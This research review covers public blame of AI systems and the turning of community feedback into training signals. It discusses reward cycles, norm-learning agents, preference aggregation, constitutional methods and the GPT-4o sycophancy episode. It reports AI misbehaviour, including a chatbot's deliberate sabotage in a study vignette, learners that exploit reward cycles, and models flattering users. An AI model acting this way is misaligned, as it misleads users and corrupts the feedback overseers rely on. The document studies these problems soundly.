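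Despite the title, participants gave higher ratings for blame than for punishment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans rated the robot's blame for the deaths at 3.13 and the punishment it deserved at 2.64. The Dutch online participants gave 2.59 and 2.18. The title is based on a statistical analysis of the online studies, in which people's beliefs about whether the robot could think and feel helped to predict how much they would punish it, but not how much they would blame it. This difference faded when the researchers accounted for what the American participants would have done in the robot's place, because believing the robot could feel then predicted blame too. In the laboratory, these beliefs predicted neither blame nor punishment. The study gives little reason to think that people punish robots without blaming them.

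### Does the robot know what it is doing?

If Strawson is right that people resent the will behind an act, they should blame a machine only when they see something like a guilty mind in it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this on 513 people in the United States. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

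Participants' judgements depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. They thought it wrong for any of the three to use the fertiliser knowingly, and they credited all three with about the same knowledge. Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis only "had information" about the pollution, and participants were no more inclined to use these for the robot than for the employee. However, the story had told them that the robot knew, and they may simply have accepted this. In the study by Lima and colleagues, by contrast, participants thought medical and military machines were barely aware of their actions.

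In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart varied what a robot could understand. All 347 participants read about a robot that used a fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version of the robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none of pollution or human health. A second version also had concepts of pollution and human health, and could form and test hypotheses about what people think. A third had all of these abilities and something analogous to emotions.

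Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew of the risk, and they blamed it less than the other two. Adding emotions made no difference. Himma holds that a target of blame must have feelings, and this result is some evidence that people do not require them, although the story described only an analogue of emotion. Participants judged the act about equally wrong in all three versions, so people can apparently think a machine acted wrongly without blaming it much. Real cases seem to follow a similar pattern. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* (2024) reports a study by Minjoo Joo in which participants blamed AI systems more for real wrongs when they saw the systems as having more human-like minds.

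In the experiment that compared an employee, a company and a robot, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented any harm. With humans, worse outcomes usually bring more blame. Stuart and Kneer think that once there are victims, people may look for a human who can answer for the harm, and so blame the robot less. They warn that a robot that learned from such blame could come to prefer riskier actions. However, the evidence for this effect is thin. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew of the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. In the later experiment on what robots understand, the outcome made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot.

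People may praise machines less than humans even when they blame both about equally. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two studies of about 200 Americans each, using real defendants from Florida. In one study a human judge or an AI program advised on bail, and in the other they decided it. Participants blamed the humans and the programs to a similar degree and expected both to justify themselves, but when the program made the decision, they praised it less than a human judge. The similar blame may partly reflect how little blame anyone received, since statements about blame were among those participants agreed with least.

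Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) review 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and conclude that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. How much they attribute depends on the machine's appearance and behaviour, the age and culture of the people judging, and the setting, such as war. Consistent with this, people in a driving study that Dolan (2023) describes in *Held responsible, yet mere tools* gave an AI assistant some of the responsibility but still saw it primarily as a tool. Few of the 36 studies measured perceived moral agency directly, so Tok and colleagues also count blame as a sign of it. This makes their review less useful for explaining blame, because perceived moral agency can't be an independent explanation of blame if blame is part of the evidence for it.

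### One assistant's sabotage

A person who blames one machine may come to think worse of other machines. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had 720 Americans read about a workplace assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software to do its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to act immorally.

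Participants who read about a chatbot's sabotage rated chatbot assistants in general at 3.93, compared with 2.74 among those who read the harmless version. For human assistants, the figures were 3.49 and 2.67, and the two increases did not differ significantly. The sabotage also made participants think chatbot assistants deserved less moral concern (3.45 instead of 3.82). Concern for human assistants fell by about the same amount, from a much higher level.

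A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. This time participants thought worse of all AIs after an AI's sabotage, but not of all humans after a human's, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard.

The comparison isn't quite even, because people know many humans, including themselves, and so learn little about the rest from one bad human assistant. Generalising from one AI can also be sensible. If a thousand copies of the insurance agent share the same parameters, a lie by one is good evidence about the others, but much weaker evidence about another company's product. If customers distrusted all AI because of the lie, a careful developer would lose business because of a careless one, and would have less to gain from being careful.

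### The crumple zone and the shield

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people who work alongside machines will take the blame when automated systems fail. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the nearest human absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although long reliance on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. A nurse is in a similar position if a care robot failed to bring a patient's lunch and the family blames the nurse.

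Others fear the opposite, that people will blame the machine when its makers or owners deserve the blame. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) see Air Canada as having attempted to shift blame in this way after its chatbot misled a customer. The airline tried to distance itself from what the chatbot had said, but it lost and had to answer for the chatbot's statements just as it would for the rest of its website.

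Courts may reject this excuse while the public accepts it. Kneer and Stuart think their fertiliser experiment shows that people shift blame from a company to its robot when the robot is more sophisticated. But the difference in how much participants blamed the company was not quite statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, participants may have reasonably thought worse of the company for leaving its fields to a robot with no concept of pollution, rather than shifting blame to the more sophisticated robot.

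In three studies, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked 1,153 participants to rate from 0 to 6 how much blame an AI system, its developer and its user (a technology firm or a hospital) deserved. In the first study, the firm's system rejects a job applicant, Taylor. In the other two, the hospital's system classifies Taylor as non-urgent, and after eight hours Taylor either gets medicine from a doctor or dies. The system gives no reason, an acceptable reason, or a discriminatory one, such as that Taylor is a woman.

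A discriminatory reason led participants to blame the developer more, and the user somewhat more, but barely affected how much they blamed the AI system. Taylor's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. What best predicted blame for the machine was whether people thought a machine could be to blame at all. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written explanations by the points they made, and estimated how each point went together with blame:

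| Point in the participant's explanation | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decided, or is to blame | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| Nobody can blame a machine | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| People programmed it | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| People should oversee it, or its user is to blame | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

Chance could account for the differences smaller than 0.3. People who blamed the machine also blamed its developer slightly more, which is the opposite of what the shield theory predicts. The third row shows a possible trade-off, however. Participants who pointed out that people had programmed the system blamed it less and the developer more, so a developer might gain if the public forgot about the programming. That may be hard to achieve, since telling some participants that the hospital's system had learned without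 explicit rules from its developer didn't significantly change whom they blamed.

*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, also suggests that people hold humans responsible for what an AI does. It finds that ordinary judgements closely match the view that the humans causally accountable for an AI's actions deserve blame or praise for them, even if they didn't intend those actions.

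None of this tests Elish's worry very well. The user in the hospital story was the hospital, with no nurse or junior doctor to take the blame. Participants also rated all three parties, which may have reminded them that more than one party could be to blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a paper on how people blame property and its owners, points out that someone who sees harm looks for an agent to blame and might settle on the only one offered. A reader who sees the headline "AI sends dying patient home" is offered only the AI.

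The participants in these studies also had no personal stake. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) looked at people who did, in three preregistered studies of wrongs involving both a human and an AI, with 1,259 participants in total. People attributed moral responsibility to the AI when they had committed the transgression themselves, but not when someone else had.

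This is compatible with what Lima and colleagues found about developers. Bystanders may blame both a machine and the people behind it, while those people use the machine to excuse themselves. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that users may rationalise harm by saying that "the system decided". A doctor who says this after following a bad recommendation may believe it, even if her patients don't. The more immediate danger may be that people who rely on machines take less care because they feel less responsible for the results. If so, blame from the public could do some good, provided the doctor had a real chance to overrule the system. If the hospital gave her ten seconds for each case, blaming her would only make her a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little chance to prevent.

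### The satisfaction gap

Even if the right people are blamed, victims may want a different punishment. Ungless and colleagues propose the term "satisfaction gap" for cases in which the law's response to harm by an AI leaves victims and the public unsatisfied, whether it punishes the AI or a human in its place. Danaher's retribution gap depends on whether anyone deserves punishment, whereas the satisfaction gap depends on how people feel about the outcome, so either could exist without the other. For example, a court might justly convict a negligent manager, but the victim's family might still feel that the AI that killed him had gone unpunished.

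The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that victims cannot choose to be satisfied by punishing something other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Ungless and colleagues use this argument against proposals to punish only a human stand-in. The philosopher Trystan Goetze compares blame without a responsible subject to "shouting into the void". Ungless and colleagues think that expressing such blame may itself help the victims, and that publicly punishing an AI could show developers what standards people expect.

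But satisfaction alone can't justify a punishment, since a crowd might be satisfied to see an innocent programmer go to prison. Punishing an AI that feels nothing avoids that injustice, but it could leave other patients at risk if it placates a family that would otherwise have demanded safer software. Ungless and colleagues recognise that companies may use machines to distance themselves from harm. They want researchers to find out what the public expects before courts or lawmakers settle on a response.

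The satisfaction gap is still a hypothesis. Lima and colleagues measured how much people wanted to punish a machine, but not whether any particular punishment would satisfy them. It is also unclear what people would count as punishing an AI. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has suggested deletion as a counterpart to the death penalty, and work for the public good as a counterpart to community service. Both seem odd for software, since the company may keep other copies of a deleted system, and a system that does public work may only be doing what it was built to do.

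People may also act differently from what they say in surveys. Ungless and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own money to leave the computer with less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Someone who calmly tells a researcher that punishing a machine is useless may still do it when angry, and victims may be angrier than survey participants who have read a few sentences about a stranger.

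Ungless and colleagues also ask whether blame is zero-sum, so that blaming the machine leaves less for its maker, and whether companies could deliberately use a human-like design to attract blame to the machine. To test both, researchers could tell all participants about the same accident, randomly vary whether the system apologised in a human voice, and let only half the participants condemn it. They would then ask everyone how much the company should pay.

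## How a community's evaluations can be turned into a training signal

A family that condemns a care robot may want money from its maker, but usually also wants the next robot to behave better. The developer may receive thousands of such reactions, including complaints, thanks and star ratings. To train a machine on them, someone has to decide what each reaction means and what to do when people disagree, and both decisions affect what the machine learns.

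### What a judgement says

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use rewards to reinforce behavior or to communicate what they want. Suppose a woman gives her dog a biscuit for each step it takes along the path to the house. She might be using the biscuits to draw the dog along the path. Or she might be telling the dog that it is going the right way, and expecting it to work out where she wants it to go.

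Participants trained a virtual dog in a yard of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and was supposed to reach the house by going up two tiles and then right two tiles, staying off the four garden tiles. After each step, the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1).

Imagine an owner who praises every good step and scolds every bad one. This seems sensible, but a dog that only wanted as much praise as possible would never go home. It could walk up, up and right along the path, cut down through two garden tiles, and step out of the garden at its starting point. The three steps on the path and the step out of the garden earn praise, and the two steps onto garden tiles earn a scolding. Each lap therefore brings

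4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1

and the dog can start again. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle.

In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs. The responses of 36 of them created at least one such cycle, even by their own estimates of how many scoldings a dog would accept to get praise or a treat. The lap through the garden earned +1.20 on average. In a later experiment, participants watched one dog improve and praised its correct steps less as it did. After a week of perfect behaviour, the lap no longer earned a clear net reward, but participants were still rewarding each correct step.

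Another 540 people then trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Some tried to maximise it, while others treated it as evidence of what the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to keep to the path, but participants were much better at getting the second kind into the house. The maximisers tended to collect praise on the path without going in, and their teachers did not cut the praise to stop them. The results changed little when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

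The programs that treated feedback as evidence used Bayes' rule, which in simplified form is

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × P(feedback | target)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the target is the behaviour the teacher has in mind. Suppose a program initially assigns equal probability to the teacher wanting it on the path and wanting it in the garden. It assumes that she praises a right step 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. One praised step on the path raises the probability of "path" to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. A third would barely change the probability, so the program has no reason to seek more praise.

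People seem to think of punishment in a similar way. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports that people expect a punishment that carries a message but imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does impose a loss.

The participants knew that the dogs and children they trained were virtual, and nobody told them they were teaching an AI system. But Ho and colleagues point out that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create reward cycles when they train machines. If customers thank the insurance agent after every clear answer, and its developer trains it to get as many thanks as possible, it could learn to spread one explanation over ten messages. Turner argues that training need not make an agent want reward, but training would strengthen this stalling whether or not the agent cared about being thanked. The risk is lower when people compare whole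 answers, as they usually do in RLHF, than when an agent works in many steps and gets feedback on each.

It may be easier for a developer to change how a program interprets feedback than to change how people give it. In simulations, teachers who gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished detours taught every kind of program, but real participants didn't switch to this strategy even when their own was failing. The program's interpretation must still match what people mean. Sixteen of the first 39 participants seemed to judge whether the dog was on a permitted tile, and would reward it for walking along the path in the wrong direction. A program that treated their praise as a sign that the step led toward the house would therefore learn the wrong lesson.

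### Learning what a group punishes

Unlike a dog's owner, who knows what she wants, a community may not have decided what a machine should do. The machine then has to work this out from how people treat one another. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn this way in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Joel Leibo, a co-author, later developed a theory of appropriateness that also explains norms by patterns of approval.

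The agents play a game in which they plant and eat red, green and blue berries. The larger a colour's share of the berries, the faster that colour grows, so everyone would have more to eat if they all planted the same colour. But half of them prefer red and half green, and they would all rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so the others can see who has been planting. They can also zap each other with a beam. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. If it is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while.

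Every agent sees a public record of who had a chance to zap whom, what the scene looked like, and whether they did it. A zap counts as disapproval, and a missed chance to zap counts as approval. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that here estimates the probability that the group would disapprove of what is happening in a scene. The agent then receives an internal bonus or penalty for its own zaps:

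| What the agent does | Classifier's estimate of disapproval | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps | 0.5 or more | +α |
| Zaps | Below 0.5 | −β |
| Does not zap | Any | 0 |

In the main experiments β was twice α, so the penalty for a zap that the group would not support was twice the reward for one that it would. The agents learn, without being given a rule such as "plant red", to punish what the group punishes and to avoid being zapped, which makes them lose food and points. A zap therefore works in both of the ways that Ho and colleagues distinguish, as an incentive for the agent it hits and as information for everyone who sees the record.

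Over 20 runs, groups with this classifier were more likely to settle on one colour than groups without it, and they earned more reward even counting the penalties for being zapped. They did not zap less overall, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and when. A second game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave similar results.

Some groups, however, settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and zapped those who didn't plant, the classifiers learned this pattern and the agents then enforced it. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to the arbitrariness of many human norms. It also shows a risk of training machines on sanctions, since a machine can learn exactly what its community enforces and still help keep everyone in a situation they dislike.

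The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let learning continue in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell, possibly because the agents forgot how to respond to offences that nobody committed any more. But a classifier that has stopped learning can't adjust if the community changes its view of what counts as an offence.

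Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that people could sanction machines through the same channel machines use on each other. Human drivers and self-driving cars could honk at one another or leave one-star reviews, and a shared database would let the cars learn each city's customs. They did not test this with people. In their game, every agent knows which events are sanctions, whereas a real horn may mean "that was rude" or "look out". They think drivers can usually tell which is meant from the context.

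Treating silence as approval seems to be a bigger problem. Suppose everyone hates it when a car pushes into a queue, but only one driver in twenty honks. A classifier trained on the honks would put the probability of disapproval at 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.5, and the car would learn that pushing in is fine. Pedestrians frightened by the car may have no way to signal their disapproval. A developer could lower the threshold, but would first need to know how often people keep quiet about things they mind.

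### Praise for reckless rescuers

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) fixed in advance what agents praise and blame. His 100 agents live on an island without food and must cross bridges to find some. They may fall into the water, go hungry or get lost, so they often need each other's help. Three numbers between −1 and +1 represent each agent's courage, generosity and honesty. In one version of the simulation, agents praise those who rescue others, share food or tell the truth about where food is, and blame those who don't. Praise strengthens the tendency behind an act, and blame weakens it.

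Stenseke compared this version with others in which the agents learned from something else or did not learn at all. These are average death rates, on his own scale, from ten runs of each:

| What the agents learned from | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.45 |
| Their own interests | 3.04 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 |
| A mix of selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 |

Agents that learned from praise and blame did only slightly better than agents that didn't learn, and the runs without learning varied so much that chance could explain the difference. Stenseke thinks praise encouraged agents to be reckless and give too much away. When agents didn't learn, those who sacrificed themselves tended to die before they could pass on their traits, so the population became more cautious.

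His agents learned what their community praised, but the community praised self-sacrifice too readily for such a dangerous place. If it had praised only rescues with a reasonable chance of success, the same learning method might have saved more lives.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers of language models more often ask people which of two answers is better. To turn the choices into scores, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

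P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. If 70 out of 100 people prefer A, the gap that fits their choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and 99 votes out of 100 give about 4.6.

The gap depends on how many people chose A, not on how much they cared. If 70 people find a joke mildly funny and it deeply hurts the other 30, the gap is still 0.85. The gap is also 0.85 if all 100 people are undecided and each picks A seven times out of ten. Nobody in the undecided group loses much whichever answer the model gives, but the joke hurts the same 30 people every time.

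Sometimes no set of scores fits people's preferences. For example, a third of people might rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can match all three preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. The model fits best by giving all three answers the same score, but it then predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one.

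Developers can also ask people whether they approve of each answer. Suppose a community has a group of 60 people and a group of 40. Answer A has the approval of 95% of the larger group but only 15% of the smaller one, while 60% of each group approve of answer B. Which answer wins depends on how the developer combines the groups:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 100 people | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
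| Average the two groups, with equal weight | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Use the less favourable group | 0.15 | 0.60 | B |
| Multiply the two groups' approval rates | 0.14 | 0.36 | B |

Pooling satisfies three more people, but 34 of the 37 who don't approve of A belong to the smaller group. If that happens on question after question, the same people keep losing, and they have little reason to accept the result.

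The other rules have drawbacks too. If the developer uses the less favourable group's rating, a small group can block an answer that almost everyone else wants, even if it does so because it despises the people the answer would help. The result also depends on who draws the boundaries between groups. Multiplication is especially sensitive to this, because 80% approval in each of two groups gives 0.64, while 80% in each of five groups gives only 0.33. Choosing a rule is therefore partly a moral decision about how much each group's disapproval should count, and the developer can't settle it from the ratings alone.

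There is some evidence that current reward models favour some groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions that various reward models favour with those of different social groups. Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, so they consistently favoured certain groups' opinions over others'. We can't tell from this whether pooling was the cause, since the choice of raters or the text the models first learned from could have the same effect.

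### Delphi

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, released Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday situations. They trained it on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgements, many from paid online workers in the United States. Other people who checked Delphi's verdicts agreed with more than 90% of them.

Members of the public then tried Delphi online and soon found strange answers. For instance, it approved of genocide when the question added that this would make everybody happy. It had presumably learned that making people happy is usually good, and few workers would have thought to judge that combination. High agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence about the unusual ones that people will look for when they want to test or misuse a machine.

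Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi turned what some people say into verdicts about what others ought to do, and that it hid disagreement by giving a single answer. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as an experiment in describing people's moral judgements and warned users not to take its advice. That answers part of the objection, but a description of what people think would also need to report when they disagree.

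### Rules from the public

A developer can ask people for principles instead of asking them to judge cases. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, trains a model to revise and compare its own answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution. Anthropic's staff had compiled the list, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write one.

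The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the country by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. Many of today's agents can send emails, so developers would now find it harder to justify excluding that statement.

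A program then sorted participants into two groups by their votes. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' estimated approval rates, as in the last row of the table above. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Since neither group's approval can exceed 100%, a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group approved.

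The researchers rewrote the statements as instructions, then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, disability and religion. Raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's for harmlessness. That preference was equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

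The models also differed in ways that fit their constitutions. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, whereas the other declined to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, so they relied on comparisons like this.

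On a survey of political opinions, the public's model matched Americans' views less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it refused to give an opinion more often. This does not necessarily mean the training failed, because the public had asked for an impartial model. People may want a machine to say something different from what they would say themselves, so a developer who trained a model to imitate their opinions could go against their wishes.

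*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when someone who rejects them is using it. The cut-off reduces this problem by requiring broad support in both groups, but more than a quarter of a group could still reject a principle that passed. The two groups also came from a statistical analysis of votes, so a religious or ethnic minority with its own concerns might not have shown up as a group.

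### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out whether they agreed with the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. Without reading the document, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

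The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

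The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and tested which brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, for instance that people would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the second method would not work for a million people, because no researcher could read all their explanations.

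OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers considered risks that participants judging one conversation at a time had no reason to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason to hesitate, but it means the public had only an advisory role. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Unlike Huang and colleagues, it did not report training a model on the result and comparing it with one trained without public input, so we can't tell from the survey how the changes to the document affected any model.

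### Recording who disagreed

Some newer projects try to give people a larger role than voting or ranking. In a study from *The urban right to AI* (2026), workshop participants worked out criteria for judging a model's output, then compared a model trained on people's preferences with the original. Most modestly preferred the trained model. Two people who joined after the workshops showed no clear preference. The workshops may have taught people to notice improvements that outsiders missed, or made them favour a model they had helped to shape. Two people are too few to tell, but other projects could test this by asking people who took no part to judge the same outputs.

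*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement in the constitution itself. The paper discusses models that a country develops for its own public, using Denmark as its example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the main text and one or more minority versions of equal standing, with a note of who proposed each and why. Dissenting opinions in constitutional courts also record disagreement, and later majorities sometimes adopt them. Anyone could see from the document if the same community always ended up in the minority.

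Beltoft and colleagues leave it to those who train and use a model to decide what it should do when a user asks about a contested matter. The model could present several positions, follow the main text unless a local organisation had chosen a minority version, or pass the decision to a person. Presenting several positions works for a question about euthanasia but not for a care robot that must decide whether to tell a daughter about her mother's fall. The robot can't both tell her and keep quiet, so someone would still have to choose a rule for combining judgements.

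Beltoft and colleagues have tested their process only in a simulation. The constitution remained stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that good-faith members held three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. Anyone trying to capture a real constitution would therefore do better to target the seats than to recruit citizens, and the result doesn't show how to protect those seats.

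Under this proposal, a disagreement counts as contested only if it concerns values rather than facts, survives informed discussion, and is shared by a section of the community rather than held only by individuals. The last condition would keep the document from filling up with personal complaints, but it would also have excluded the views of an abolitionist who had not yet found any allies.

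## Whether a community's approval tracks right conduct

Even a constitution that records every minority view can produce a badly behaved machine, because people sometimes approve of bad conduct. Training reinforces whatever behavior earned approval, including flattery and mistakes nobody noticed. The practical side of Socrates' question and Garrison's case is therefore whether anyone can tell when approval is deserved.

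### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

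A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer gives user ratings a weight of *w* and everything else, such as accuracy, a weight of 1 − *w*. A frank answer gets 0.5 from users and 0.9 for everything else, while a flattering answer gets 0.9 and 0.6. The totals are

frank answer: 0.9 − 0.4*w*

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. OpenAI did not give its real weights. But in the example, users like flattery equally at every value of *w*, so a developer can change which answer wins without any change in what people approve of.

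Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery among its release checks, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that such doubts could block a release even when user tests look good.

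Users did prefer the new version at first. But the testers knew the company's written standards for the model and were looking for faults, so their disapproval was better evidence than the approval of a larger group.

### Flattery in newer models

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's voters had decided that all these posters were in the wrong, but eleven models, including GPT-4o, took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

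The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, so thumbs-up feedback would have favored the flattering model.

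The person who rates such an answer is involved in the quarrel. The other person, who may now never get an apology, doesn't see the answer and can't rate it. The Reddit voters could be wrong too, since they heard only one side, but they had less at stake. Cheng and colleagues also found that their result held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

Newer models vary widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or challenge. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised the rate for every model, by about 7 percentage points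 on average. The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement (34%) than with those who were very open to it (14%).

Claude shows a similar weakness under pressure in conversations with real users. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic (2026) used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

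These percentages come from different tests, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking companies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites evidence that a model's score can change substantially when a user phrases a claim as a question. It also mentions the concern that researchers usually score with an automated judge without checking it against people's perceptions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their judge, which agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

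It is also unclear whether sycophancy is becoming more or less common. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report for the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models faded over time, while sycophancy was one of three that grew. Still, developers can make sycophancy rare, at least under test conditions, since one model wrongly agrees with fewer than one in 500 test messages.

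### Is approval to blame?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three small models were already sycophantic before they were trained on preferences, although many researchers assume that models learn to flatter because people reward it. The models' developers had published a copy from each stage of training, in which a model first learns to predict text, then imitates example answers, and only then learns from preferences between answers. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

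On one test, the models sided with the user's stated opinion more than 70% of the time before they had learned to imitate answers. This may be because, in ordinary writing, a person who has just set out their views usually reaches a conclusion that supports them.

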